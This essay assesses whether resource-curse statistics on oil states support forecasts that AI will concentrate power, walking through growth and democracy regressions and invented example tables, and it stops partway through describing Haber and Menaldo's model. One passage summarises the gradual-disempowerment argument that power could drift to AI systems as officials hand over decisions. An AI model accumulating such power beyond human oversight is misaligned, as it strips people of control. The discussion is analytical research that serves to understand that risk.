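# What Resource-Curse Statistics Can and Cannot Say About AI and the Concentration of Power

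## The resource curse and the AI forecast that borrows from it

The intelligence curse is a forecast about what will happen to ordinary people once AI can do their jobs. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published it in April 2025 as a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse*. They modelled it on the resource curse, the claim that wealth in oil or minerals slows countries' economic growth, or makes them become or stay less democratic. The argument is that a government funded by oil has little need of its citizens, and that governments and companies funded by AI would need people even less. Scholars of oil states have long disagreed over the statistical evidence on whether the resource curse exists, how large it is and where it applies, and their dispute also bears on the forecast.

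### The argument and its evidence

Drago and Laine begin by arguing that "powerful actors", their term for states, corporations and bureaucracies, treat people well for two reasons. People bring in money, as taxes or profits, and they can threaten a ruler's power by voting or revolting. A state that taxes its residents earns more when they earn more, so it has a reason to build schools, roads and honest courts. A technology company short of programmers offers them high salaries and perks such as free laundry. In both cases, people gain bargaining power, which they use to win some things the state or firm would rather not pay for.

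The next step is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any work a person can do. Drago and Laine assume it will be cheaper and faster than people. Firms then earn their money from AI systems, and states earn theirs by taxing those firms. Schooling, wages and unemployment benefits no longer earn back what they cost, so powerful actors cut them. People who lose their wages also lose the leverage that made others listen to them, so they cannot bargain to regain it. The result is power concentration, a lasting shift of political control to a few people or organisations that the rest can no longer check.

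Drago and Laine expect all this to be worse with AI than with oil. An oil state still needs people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, but AI and robots could replace most of them. Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to build other industries, while AI does not run out and keeps improving.

Drago and Laine cite oil and mining states as evidence that the mechanism is real. Their main example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has over $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where, by the World Bank's estimate, 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. For the general claim that resource-rich countries grow more slowly and have more poverty, they cite papers by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, economists best known for their work on institutions. They cite Karl (1997) and Centeno (1997) for the claim that a state with income from natural resources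 does not bother to tax. By their figures, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD members, mostly rich countries, in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in Congo. Drago and Laine write that when other states' accounts start to look like these, the intelligence curse is taking hold.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The $24 trillion is the estimated value of minerals still in the ground, not income that a government has received and could have spent on schools. Norway and Congo also get similar shares of their state revenue from resources, roughly 30% and 33%, although Norway has among the highest living standards in the world and Congo among the lowest. That share doesn't explain the difference between the two countries, so it would be hard to use as a warning sign of which outcome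 AI will bring.

Drago and Laine explain the Norwegian case by allowing two ways to escape the curse. One is good institutions. Norway has put its oil income into a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and they cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that countries that were already fairly democratic when they discovered oil avoided the political damage. Drago and Laine don't think many countries can copy this. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry, pointed out that Norway had a stable democracy, a working bureaucracy and little corruption before it had any oil. The other way is a diversified economy in which people's work still matters, and their example is Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 programme. They expect this route to be harder with AI, since nobody will be preparing for it to run out.

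Drago and Laine consider a third route and reject it. Eibl and Hertog find that autocrats who face a credible threat of revolt sometimes head it off by building a welfare state, as most of the Gulf monarchies did. Drago and Laine reply that the ruler still has an incentive to neglect people and can later withdraw the welfare, and that surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would make revolt much less threatening. The last claim is about future technology, so data on oil states can't confirm or refute it.

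Drago and Laine also support their forecast with the history of metal weapons. In a later essay of *The Intelligence Curse*, they grant that an incentive does not guarantee an outcome, since cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia. But they argue that power centralised when weapons were made of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small warrior elite could carry them, and spread out again when iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies. This part of their case would survive if the resource curse turned out to be a statistical artefact, though a few ancient episodes may be weak evidence. The resource curse is the only precedent they offer that social scientists have measured across many modern states.

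### A parallel argument about taxes

Three months earlier, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) had made a related argument about the state's incentives. States have historically needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave them reason to educate people and grant them political rights. Rentier states, which live mainly on outside income such as oil money, show what happens when that need is weaker. If AI comes to produce much of a country's output, it will also generate much of the tax revenue, and democratic participation will lose one of its main drivers.

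The two arguments match up to this point but differ on redistribution. Drago and Laine fear that the state will stop paying for its people. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what follows if it does pay. Citizens who live on state support funded by AI depend on the government for money instead of financing it, which gives the government leverage it did not have before. People could be comfortable and still have lost their say, an outcome Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Universal basic income would not fix this and might make it worse.

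They also differ over who ends up in charge. In the intelligence curse, it is human rulers and owners, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think a great deal of power could pass to AI systems themselves, without any scheming, as officials and managers hand over decisions too fast and complex for them to follow. No oil state offers a comparable case, because somebody always owned the wells. The oil evidence can therefore bear on their argument about tax revenue, which is one of several (others concern soldiers, judges and culture), but not on whether AI systems could end up in power.

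Other writers have since used the analogy with fewer caveats. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use by the token (the small unit of text that AI models read and write), names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and adds that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". But Drago and Laine quote evidence that Oman's public services grew rapidly and its child mortality collapsed.

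### Rent, rentier states and two different curses

In economics, rent is income above the cost of producing something, where that cost includes a normal return on the capital invested. If a barrel of oil costs $15 to find and pump, including that return, and sells for $70, the remaining $55 is resource rent. By extension, AI rents are income from AI systems, chips and data centres above the cost of supplying them, no matter who receives that income.

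The modern idea of a rentier state comes from Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 study of Iran. Mahdavy applied the term to countries that regularly receive large rents from abroad, and he counted Suez Canal tolls and pipeline transit fees as well as oil revenue. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, gave a fuller definition with four conditions: rent dominates the economy, it comes from abroad, only a few people generate it while the majority distribute or spend it, and the government is its main recipient. The Arab oil states of the time fitted this definition closely. Oil supplied over 90% of their budget revenue and at least 95% of their exports, and employed no more than 2 to 3% of the labour force.

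Beblawi described how such a state spends the money. Kuwait's ruler had the government buy land from notable families at prices that bore little relation to the market. Gulf governments gave a public job to nearly every citizen who wanted one. They also levied virtually no taxes, and Beblawi thought that citizens who pay nothing are "far less demanding in terms of political participation". Kulveit and colleagues fear something close to this generous, unaccountable government. Drago and Laine mostly have in mind another kind of oil state, where a small clique keeps the money and everyone else goes without. Both kinds exist, and evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

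The fiscal logic comes from Giacomo Luciani's chapter on "allocation" and "production" states in Beblawi and Luciani's *The Rentier State* (1987). A production state lives off its domestic economy, so it needs that economy to thrive. An allocation state lives off income from abroad. Gray, in *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States*, quotes the key step, which is that while the government does not tax the domestic economy, growth at home adds nothing to its income, so the state can exist and expand without that growth. Reversing this reasoning gives what Moore, in *Revenue, State Formation and Quality of Governance*, calls the fiscal contract proposition that states dependent on broad taxes tend towards accountable, representative government.

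Beblawi's definition requires the rent to be external, because rent earned inside a country needs a vigorous productive sector at home to pay it. A government that taxes an AI company whose customers are mostly domestic is collecting internal rent and would not meet the definition. In the AI scenario, the productive sector is vigorous but employs hardly anyone, a case Beblawi had no reason to consider. Others use a broader definition. Malik, in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, would include income from foreign aid, remittances and the government's own manipulation of the economy, and thinks the existing literature overstates the role of oil.

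People also use "resource curse" for several claims at once. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, list autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. The claims about growth and democracy matter most here. Frankel (2026), in *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*, describes the economic version as the negative effects that a booming commodity sector can have on a country's overall growth. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, introduced the political version as a suspected exception to the rule that governments tend to become more democratic as incomes rise. Some scholars thought that this effect shrinks or disappears when the income comes from oil.

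The economic and political versions of the resource curse could each be true without the other. A country might grow quickly on oil and remain an autocracy, or stagnate and hold free elections. Drago and Laine introduce the curse in its economic form, as slow growth and poverty, and then draw political conclusions from it. But in their own scenario AI produces enormous wealth, so a finding that oil slows growth would barely support their argument even if it were solid. They need the political version, along with a separate claim that governments living on rent spend less on their people.

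### What a regression can and cannot show

Most of the evidence on either version comes from regressions. The small made-up example below shows how they work and how they go wrong. Its democracy scores run from 0 to 100, as in some studies that rescale Polity, a widely used rating of how democratic a country's institutions are.

| Invented country | Elected parliament before oil? | Oil income per head, 1980 | Oil income per head, 2000 | Democracy score, 1980 | Democracy score, 2000 |
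|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | $1,000 | $1,000 | 80 | 80 |
| B | Yes | $1,000 | $3,000 | 78 | 78 |
| C | No | $3,000 | $7,000 | 34 | 34 |
| D | No | $5,000 | $9,000 | 32 | 32 |

Take the year 2000 alone. Comparing different countries with one another over a single period like this gives a cross-section. A regression draws the straight line that best fits the four points, and the slope of that line is the regression coefficient. Here it is −7: each extra $1,000 of oil income per head goes with a democracy score 7 points lower. (A published coefficient also comes with a standard error, which indicates how far chance could have moved it. With four countries nobody should trust it much.)

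But the two oil-rich countries are also the two that had no parliament before the oil. A control variable takes such a difference into account. Once the regression includes the column on early parliaments, it in effect compares A with B and C with D, and the coefficient shrinks to −1. Most of the apparent effect of oil therefore reflected the earlier difference in parliaments. Researchers can only control for what somebody has measured, though, and real countries also differ in religion, colonial history, neighbours and much else.

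A panel can help with that problem because it follows the same countries over time. Country fixed effects remove every lasting difference between countries, so the estimate uses only change within each country. B, C and D all earned more from oil in 2000 than in 1980, but none of their scores changed, so the coefficient is now 0. This doesn't show that oil is harmless, because comparing 1980 with 2000 would miss any damage oil had already done in C and D before 1980.

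So correct calculations from one small table can give −7, −1 or 0. Much of the dispute over the resource curse arises in the same way, with different results calculated correctly from the same data.

Oil income can also depend on the political system, and neither a control variable nor fixed effects will reliably correct for this. Suppose the ruler of C sold drilling rights quickly because no parliament could object, while the parliaments of A and B held drilling back. Then the lack of democracy produced the oil income, and a regression that treats oil as the cause reverses cause and effect. This problem is called endogeneity, and it arises when the outcome affects the supposed cause or something else affects both. Researchers who worry about it look for changes in oil income that domestic politics did not cause, such as those that follow a jump in the world price.

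### The forum objection, and Drago's reply

A commenter raised a version of this problem almost immediately on the web forum where Drago and Laine announced their essay series. The commenter did not believe the standard story of the resource curse. They wrote that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways to be useful examples, and that the textbook account never comes close to proving that good institutions alone saved Norway. In terms of the invented table, the commenter was objecting to a comparison with two data points and no control variables.

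Drago replied with passages from the literature. Karl, a political scientist who studied oil exporters, argues that the source of a state's revenue shapes its institutions, so countries that depend on the same export develop similar governments unless serious state-building came first. Centeno, a sociologist comparing Latin America with Western Europe, argues that European rulers had to tax to fund wars, and had to build an administration to collect the taxes. War had this effect only where rulers had no easier source of money, and in nineteenth-century Latin America they often had one. Peru sold guano (seabird droppings, a valuable fertiliser), dropped a regressive tax in 1855, and put off modernising its finances while it borrowed heavily. Chile conquered nitrate fields, and by 1900 nitrate and iodine supplied half of state revenue.

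These are good passages, and they make the mechanism more believable than the Congo example does. They show rulers with easy money failing to build tax systems, in places far from the Gulf and long before oil. But they fall short as an answer to the commenter. Centeno's cases concern the state's strength and its capacity to tax, and connecting these to democracy or welfare requires a further argument. Karl, who defends the theory, describes endogeneity in the passage Drago quotes, writing that causation between economic development and institutional change constantly runs in both directions. Drago also noted that Karl's argument has nearly 5,000 citations, which shows that many scholars have found it worth discussing, but not that it is right.

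Specialists have made the commenter's complaint too. Gray, who wants to revise rentier theory but keep its core, warns that simple versions may confuse correlation with causation. He points out that Kuwait has an activist parliament while Saudi Arabia, also an oil state, has almost no democratic institutions. He also notes that Gulf politics became somewhat more plural during an oil boom in the 2000s, when the simple theory predicts it should have become less so.

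To support a forecast about AI, the statistics would first have to show that oil has a causal effect on democracy. If old parliaments explain the whole gap between the invented countries, then giving country A another $5,000 of oil income per head would not change how democratic it is, and there would be no oil effect for AI to repeat.

The size of the coefficient matters as well. Coefficients of −1 and −7 both count as "oil harms democracy", but with the first, that extra $5,000 would lower country A's score by 5 points, which might pass unnoticed. With the second, it would lower the score by 35 points, most of the way down to C.

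Another problem is transfer, the use of a finding from one setting to predict what will happen in another. Oil states have employed many of their citizens and relied on human soldiers and police, while the AI forecasts concern states that could stop doing both. A coefficient estimated from oil data cannot account for that difference by itself. A forecaster has to identify which mechanism produced the oil result, whether leaving citizens untaxed, paying police well or something else, and give reasons to think it would also operate when the money comes from data centres.

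## Resource dependence and resource abundance

The statistical case for the economic resource curse goes back largely to two Harvard economists, Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner. In *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*, Sachs and Warner (1995) found that countries with large natural resource exports relative to gross domestic product (GDP) in 1971 tended to grow slowly from then until 1989. Sachs and Warner (1997) extended the study under the same title. They compared the ratio of each country's 1970 primary exports (farm products, fuels and minerals) to its GDP with its growth in GDP per person of working age from 1970 to 1990.

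The coefficient was −9.43 across 87 countries, controlling for income in 1970. Primary exports averaged 16% of GDP, with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical country's distance from the average) of 16 percentage points. So a country at 32% grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than one at 16%, which over twenty years leaves its income about a quarter lower.

The pattern held when Sachs and Warner added controls for trade policy, investment, the rule of law and changes in export prices. With these controls, the coefficient was −10.26 across the 71 countries with enough data. They had dropped four countries with unusual figures, and putting them back gave estimates between −6.0 and −8.5. Their weakest estimate, for the 1970s alone, was −3.89, or about 0.6 percentage points of growth a year. Of the developing countries in the top quarter for resource exports, only Malaysia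 and Mauritius sustained per-person growth of 2% a year.

This finding was not specific to oil. Leaving out the 11 oil exporters in the sample barely changed the estimate, and eight other oil states, including Kuwait, Libya and Saudi Arabia, were missing for lack of data. Primary exports also include cotton, coffee and fish, which many small producers may sell for little more than their costs, so a country can have a high export share and hardly any resource rent. Sachs and Warner (2001), in *The curse of natural resources*, reply that minerals account for much of the variation between countries, so excluding farm goods makes little difference to the results.

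### A share has a denominator

Despite the word "abundance" in their title, Sachs and Warner measured resource dependence. Resource abundance is the amount of resource wealth or income a country has, usually per person, whatever the size of the rest of its economy. Resource dependence is resource income or exports as a share of a total such as GDP, all exports or state revenue. Economists often mix up the two terms. For example, *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?* plots growth against the export share of GDP and then labels the resource variable in its regressions "resource abundance".

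The distinction matters because anything that changes the rest of the economy also changes the share. If R is resource income per person and N is all other income per person, then

dependence = R ÷ (R + N)

and a country can become more dependent because R rises or because N falls. Take two more invented countries, E and F. Oil brings each of them $2,000 per person every year and has no effect on anything else. E's non-oil economy grows by 4% a year. F's does not grow at all, for reasons that have nothing to do with oil.

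| Income per person | 1950 | 1970 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: oil | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| E: everything else | $2,000 | $4,382 | $9,602 |
| **E: dependence** | **50%** | **31%** | **17%** |
| F: oil | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| F: everything else | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| **F: dependence** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |

In 1970, F looks far more dependent than E because it is poorer, although the two have the same oil income. Sachs and Warner compared dependence in 1970 with growth over the next twenty years. In our example, F did not grow over that period, while E's total income grew by about 3% a year. A line through those two points has a slope of about −16, which is steeper than the estimate from real data, even though oil does no harm in this example. Dependence appears to predict slow growth here because slow growth had already made F dependent by 1970.

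Real countries show the same pattern. Van der Ploeg (2010), in *Natural Resources*, notes that richer countries have substantially more natural capital (land and forests as well as oil and minerals) per person than poorer ones, but that it makes up a smaller share of their total wealth.

Sachs and Warner called this problem a "subtle bias" and tested for it by controlling for growth in the 1960s. If some lasting handicap had been holding F back since 1950, F should also have grown slowly in the 1960s, and the export share should no longer predict later growth after controlling for that earlier growth. In their data it still did, with a coefficient of −9.9 in 69 countries. Growth in the 1960s barely predicted growth in the next two decades. Perhaps few countries had a lasting handicap, or perhaps one decade of growth is too erratic to reveal it.

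Controlling for income in 1970 also helps. If two countries have the same total income and the same oil income, they must have the same dependence, so E and F could not distort the regression as much. But if two countries each have an income of $6,000 per person, and one gets $1,000 of it from oil while the other gets $3,000, the second has a much weaker non-oil economy. Whatever made it weak, whether bad courts or a bad location, may keep slowing its growth.

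Černý and Filer (2007), in *Natural Resources*, tested the denominator directly. They took Sachs and Warner's own data and replaced the export share with exports per person. They did the same with a second dataset, which covered 85 countries and measured dependence as natural capital's share of all capital. Both datasets showed the usual negative link between dependence and growth. Neither gave any evidence of a negative link between growth and the amount of resources per person. Černý and Filer concluded that the original result came from the small non-resource sectors of slow-growing countries. (Sachs and Warner had tried one measure of amount, land per person, and that did go with slower growth. They considered it imprecise.)

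Sachs and Warner reject the switch to measuring resources per person. They point out that Canada has more natural resources per person than Zambia, but resource production is over half of Zambia's economy and less than a tenth of Canada's. They favour the Dutch disease explanation, in which resource income raises demand for local services, pushes up wages and prices, and leaves manufacturers unable to compete abroad. If productivity gains come from manufacturing, growth then slows. This is a much greater risk for Zambia than for Canada, so resources' share of the economy is the right measure for testing the theory. The measure is still biased, because a country whose manufacturing failed for some other reason will also have a high share.

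### Brunnschweiler and Bulte's reversal

Brunnschweiler and Bulte (2008), in *The resource curse revisited and revised*, put dependence and abundance into the same regressions and tried to remove the effect of growth on dependence. Their regressions covered just over 80 countries and growth from 1970 to 2000. They measured dependence as mineral exports, including fuels, as a share of GDP, averaged over 1970 to 1989. They measured abundance using the World Bank's estimate of subsoil wealth per person, the dollar value of the oil, gas, coal and minerals still in the ground. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010), in *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"*, later obtained their data and reproduced the results.

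To deal with endogeneity, Brunnschweiler and Bulte used instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. A first regression uses these instruments to predict each country's resource dependence, and a second tests whether the predicted dependence explains growth. If the instruments are sound, slow growth cannot have produced the predicted dependence, so a link between the two is evidence that dependence affects growth.

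They used a country's openness to trade in the 1950s and 1960s and whether it had a presidential system in the early 1970s as instruments for dependence. They also treated institutional quality as endogenous and used latitude as its instrument.

Brunnschweiler and Bulte reported that resource abundance, constitutions and institutions determined how dependent a country was on resources, that dependence had no effect on growth, and that abundance raised growth and improved institutions. In this account, dependence is a symptom of weak institutions. Few people will build a factory where courts do not enforce contracts, but an oil company may still drill there, and oil then makes up most of the country's exports. They wrote that the curse "may be a red herring". In an earlier version of the paper (Brunnschweiler and Bulte 2006), they had written that it "is" one.

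### What was wrong with the wealth figures

Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke began with the World Bank's figures. Nobody trades whole national oil deposits, so the Bank had no market prices to use. Instead it started from the rent each country was currently earning, assumed that rent per unit would grow by about 3% a year, and added up the future rents after discounting them by 4% a year. For its 2000 estimates, it also assumed that every resource in every country would last another 20 years. At current rates of production, the median country actually had 17 years of oil left and 122 years of hard coal. The Bank's assumptions give

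subsoil wealth = current rent × (1.04 ÷ 0.01) × [1 − (1.03 ÷ 1.04)²⁰] = current rent × 18.3

The estimated stock of resource wealth is therefore current rents multiplied by a constant. Brunnschweiler and Bulte used its logarithm, which turns the multiplier into an added constant, so their regression in effect compared growth with current rents. For its 1994 estimates, the Bank used the 20-year assumption only where it lacked data on reserves.

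Current rents depend on investment, technology and how well a country is run, all of which also affect growth. Wealth measured in 1994 or 2000 also cannot be a starting condition for growth that began in 1970. A country that prospered in those decades may have found and pumped more oil because it prospered. Brunnschweiler and Bulte replaced one endogenous measure with another and did not use an instrument for the new one.

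Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke also found that Brunnschweiler and Bulte had accidentally calculated growth from income in current dollars, which aren't adjusted for inflation, instead of constant dollars. Average growth over the period was 5.8% a year in current dollars and 1.5% in constant dollars.

The instruments had problems too. An instrument should affect growth only through resource dependence, but openness to trade probably affects growth directly, and it was one of the strongest influences on growth in Sachs and Warner's regressions. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke also judged openness and the presidential system to be weak instruments, meaning that they predicted dependence poorly. Weak instruments make estimates noisy and bias them towards the ordinary regression result that the method was supposed to correct. Finally, the growth regressions left out investment, schooling and population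 growth, which economists normally include.

For their own estimates, van der Ploeg and Poelhekke kept the presidential system as an instrument but replaced openness with physical reserves. The reserves data came from an index of fuels and 35 minerals valued as of 1970. The index counts the reserves known in 2002 plus everything extracted up to then, so it includes deposits that nobody had discovered by 1970.

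Across 66 countries, dependence still had no statistically significant effect on growth. The estimate was in the direction of a curse, with a one-standard-deviation rise in dependence lowering growth by 0.24 percentage points a year. But its standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.8 points lower growth to 0.3 points higher. That range includes the weakest of Sachs and Warner's estimates, so the corrected result does not rule out a moderate curse. Subsoil wealth, now with reserves as its instrument, had an effect very close to zero across 50 countries.

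The claim that resource abundance increases growth therefore did not hold up, while the finding that resource dependence does not slow growth held up only in the sense that nobody could detect an effect. *Can the Natural Resource Curse Be Turned into a Blessing?* (2008) also reports that the harmful effect of dependence disappears with instrumental variables.

### Volatility

Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke suspect that this near-zero result hides two effects that cancel out. World commodity prices swing widely, and in a country that depends on commodity exports, the swings spread to the rest of the economy. This makes it harder for firms and governments to plan, which slows growth. Their earlier paper, *Volatility and the natural resource curse*, reported that resources help growth directly but that the harm from volatility outweighs the help.

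In their reply to Brunnschweiler and Bulte, they estimated both effects together for 68 countries between 1970 and 2003, again with reserves as the instrument. They defined volatility as the standard deviation of the part of yearly growth that their model could not predict. The total effect of dependence on growth was

0.057 − (0.394 × 11.803 × volatility ÷ 2)

The first number is the direct benefit. The second term is the growth lost to volatility, where 11.803 measures how much dependence adds to volatility. On balance, resources help growth when volatility is below 2.45% and harm it when volatility is higher. Norway and Bolivia both had mineral and fuel exports averaging about 15% of GDP, but Norway was below the threshold and Bolivia was above it. Only 20 of the 68 countries were below the threshold, and most of those were rich.

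The idea is plausible, but the threshold is uncertain. The direct benefit of 0.057 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and reserves were a weak instrument in this regression. The regression also averages dependence over the same years as growth, so slow growth may have caused some of the dependence. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke ran another version using dependence in 1970, which later growth cannot have affected. Applying the same formula to that version gives a threshold of about 7.6%. Average volatility in the sample was about 4%, so resources would have helped growth in the typical country even after counting the harm from volatility.

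Sachs and Warner had also tested volatility as an explanation. They added the variability of each country's export prices relative to its import prices to their regressions and found no significant effect. But output can fluctuate for reasons other than prices, so their result does not directly contradict van der Ploeg and Poelhekke.

### Other ways to measure resources

Stijns (2001), in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth Revisited*, argues for testing exports, production and reserves separately, because the claim that exporting resources slows growth differs from the claim that having them does. Researchers studying democracy also use oil income per person and oil's share of state revenue. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who dispute the link between oil and autocracy, tested it with four measures.

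| Measure | Question it can answer | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exports as a share of GDP | Does a large resource sector crowd out other industries? | Rises when the rest of the economy does badly |
| Oil income per person | Does more oil money per resident change a country? | Capable states and companies extract more from the same ground |
| Resource share of state revenue | Does it matter whether a government lives on rent or on taxes? | Rises when a government fails to collect taxes |
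| Reserves per person | Does having the resource matter, whether or not anyone extracts it? | Depends on who has looked, and on prices and technology |
| Discoveries | What changes after a find? | Companies explore more where they expect to keep the profits |

Oil income per person avoids the denominator that distorted the comparison of E and F, but the same amount of money can matter more in one country than in another. Van der Ploeg reports that Nigeria's oil revenue rose from $33 per person in 1965 to $325 in 2000, while average income stayed at around $1,100 in purchasing power. Van der Ploeg also writes that oil wealth fundamentally changed Nigeria's politics and government, and that military rulers plundered it. A regression on dollars per person would still treat Nigeria as a minor oil country, because $325 is very little by the standards of a small Gulf state. Such figures also often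 count revenue rather than rent, so a barrel that costs $60 to produce counts as much as one that costs $15.

The share of state revenue that comes from resources is the measure closest to rentier theory, and Drago and Laine use it as their warning sign. It also has the most problematic denominator, because total revenue depends on how well the state collects taxes. A government with $1,000 of oil revenue per resident and $3,000 of taxes gets 25% of its revenue from oil. If its tax offices stop working and collect only $250, the share rises to 80% without any extra oil. A researcher might then conclude that oil had weakened the state, when the state's weakness had raised the share. The share also doesn't show how much resource revenue a government receives, which is partly why Norway and Congo could look alike on it.

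Reserves seem closer to a gift of nature. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke use them as an instrument because they call it "essentially random" whether a country has resources in the ground. Known reserves depend less on chance. Stijns notes that geologists treat reserve figures as a working inventory that changes with prices, costs and technology, and that rich countries may report more because they have searched longer and better. Sachs and Warner had avoided reserves partly because experts at the US Bureau of Mines told them that many estimates were a fixed multiple of production, a flaw that later turned up in the World Bank's wealth figures.

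History gives some support to these doubts. According to van der Ploeg, the United States in 1913 was the leading producer of nearly every major industrial mineral, although other countries initially seemed to have larger reserves. The US had invested in geological surveys, mining schools and transport. Stijns still used the broadest reserve figures he could find, and they did not help to explain growth between 1970 and 1989. He argues that the bias should make reserves look worse for growth than they are, because reserves are somewhat larger in countries that were already rich, and rich countries tend to grow more slowly than poor ones that are catching up.

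### From growth to democracy

All sides agree that countries with high primary exports relative to GDP around 1970 grew slowly over the next two decades. The evidence that resources caused the slow growth is weak. The effect depends on measuring resource exports as a share of GDP, it is undetectable in van der Ploeg and Poelhekke's corrected estimates, and the volatility explanation depends on when researchers measure dependence. The evidence that resources speed up growth is no stronger.

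We can learn little from these results about whether oil keeps countries autocratic, because the regressions explain only growth. The studies' findings on institutional quality come closest to politics, but they don't cover elections or limits on a ruler's power, and they too depend on how resources are measured. Sachs and Warner found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the export share was associated with a rule-of-law score 0.88 points lower on a scale from 0 to 6. Brunnschweiler and Bulte found that abundance improved institutions, but they used the wealth figures that van der Ploeg and Poelhekke later criticised.

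For the political version of the resource curse, dependence fits the theory better than abundance does, because the rentier argument is about the share of a government's revenue that comes from resources. A country can earn a great deal of oil income per person and still raise most of its revenue from taxes, in which case the theory gives no reason to expect autocracy. But an autocrat who ruins the rest of the economy also raises the oil share, so autocracy can itself increase measured dependence.

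## Comparing countries with one another or with their own past

Scholars of the Middle East had linked oil to autocracy for decades before anyone properly tested the link across the world. Nearly all the region's oil states had been authoritarian since independence and most of their people were Muslim, so nobody could separate the effect of oil from that of religion or local history by studying the region alone. Ross therefore ran the first influential regression on this question, covering 113 countries between 1971 and 1997.

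### Ross's regression

Ross rescaled the Polity score to run from 0 to 10 and estimated

score = b₁ × oil + b₂ × minerals + b₃ × log(income per person) + b₄ × Muslim share + b₅ × OECD + b₆ × earlier score + a constant for each year

The oil variable is fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, so it measures dependence on oil. Oil, minerals, income and the earlier democracy score are all measured five years before the score on the left side of the equation. In effect, the regression compares countries that started a five-year period equally democratic and tests whether those with more oil ended it with lower scores. The year constants account for anything that affected all countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War.

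The coefficient on oil was −0.0346, with a standard error of 0.0051. A one-standard-deviation rise in oil exports lowered the score by 0.49 points over five years, or about 5 points on the 0 to 100 scale that later studies use. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, would lose 1.5 points out of 10. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm goods did not. That fits rentier theory, because farm goods earn little rent and their revenue usually goes to private producers.

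The model also implies that oil does more harm in poor countries, largely because Ross measured oil as a share of the economy, and the same oil is a much bigger share of a small economy. In a country of 20 million people, an oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if income started at $800 per person, but by only 0.16 if it started at $8,000. This difference isn't separate evidence that rich countries are safe.

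Ten of the fifteen states most reliant on oil were in the Middle East and North Africa, so Ross checked whether the regression had picked up something else about the region. Adding separate constants for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa shrank the coefficient to −0.0209. When he replaced the Middle East constant with one for the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula, the coefficient shrank to −0.0138, which is still statistically significant but 60% smaller than the original. Much of the original estimate had come from neighbouring countries that have a lot in common besides oil.

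Ross also mentioned in a footnote that oil was no longer significant when he used country fixed effects. Only income and the earlier democracy score remained significant. The dispute that began ten years later was largely about how to interpret that result.

### Saudi Arabia without oil

The claim that oil kept Saudi Arabia authoritarian implies that the country would have been more democratic without oil. Nobody can observe a Saudi Arabia without oil, so researchers need something else to compare the real country with.

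A simple comparison of Saudi Arabia with rich Western democracies such as Denmark could overstate the effect of oil. Denmark has had an elected parliament since the mid-1800s, while Saudi Arabia's founder united the country by conquest and proclaimed it a kingdom in 1932. Without oil, Saudi Arabia might have resembled Jordan or Yemen, neither of which is a democracy. In that case, most of the gap between Saudi Arabia and Denmark has nothing to do with oil. Ross's controls for religion and OECD membership account for only some of the differences between the two countries.

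With fixed effects, the substitute is Saudi Arabia itself in other years. Each country gets its own constant:

score = country constant + year constant + b × oil + controls

The country constant absorbs Saudi Arabia's average score and average oil income. The estimate of b then depends on whether Saudi Arabia's score was below its own average in years when its oil income was above average, after allowing for worldwide changes. Denmark's higher average score no longer affects the estimate.

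This solves one problem but can hide oil's lasting effects. Prospectors struck oil in Saudi Arabia only six years after the kingdom was founded, so the country has almost no past without oil to compare with. If oil has kept it authoritarian ever since, most of the damage is in the country constant, where it is counted as part of Saudi Arabia's history. The year constants preserve some evidence, because Saudi Arabia's score falls relative to other countries' scores when they become more democratic and it does not.

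Fixed effects also don't control for causes that change over time. If a new government both holds elections and attracts oil companies, the country's constant won't separate the effect of oil from the effect of the change in government.

### Two centuries of data

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that earlier studies compared countries with one another over a few decades. They wanted to follow each country for as long as possible, ideally from before it had a resource industry. Their main regression covers 163 countries from 1800 to 2006, although many of the series start later. Three of their four resource measures are income per person from oil, from all fuels, and from fuels and metals together. The fourth is the share of government revenue from resources, which they could compile for only 18 countries.

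They first looked individually at 53 countries that had relied on resources. In eight, democracy seemed to fall as resource income rose. In 19 the two rose together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern.

They then put all the countries into one regression, using an error correction model. This kind of model separates the immediate effect of a change from the level that a country eventually settles at. Their main version is

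ΔD = country constant + year constant + φ × D₋₁ + β × R₋₁ + δ × ΔR + controls

D is the Polity score on a scale from 0 to 100, and R is oil income per person in thousands of dollars. The symbol Δ means the change from the previous year, and the subscript −1 means the previous year's value. The controls are income, civil war, and the spread of democracy in the region and the world.

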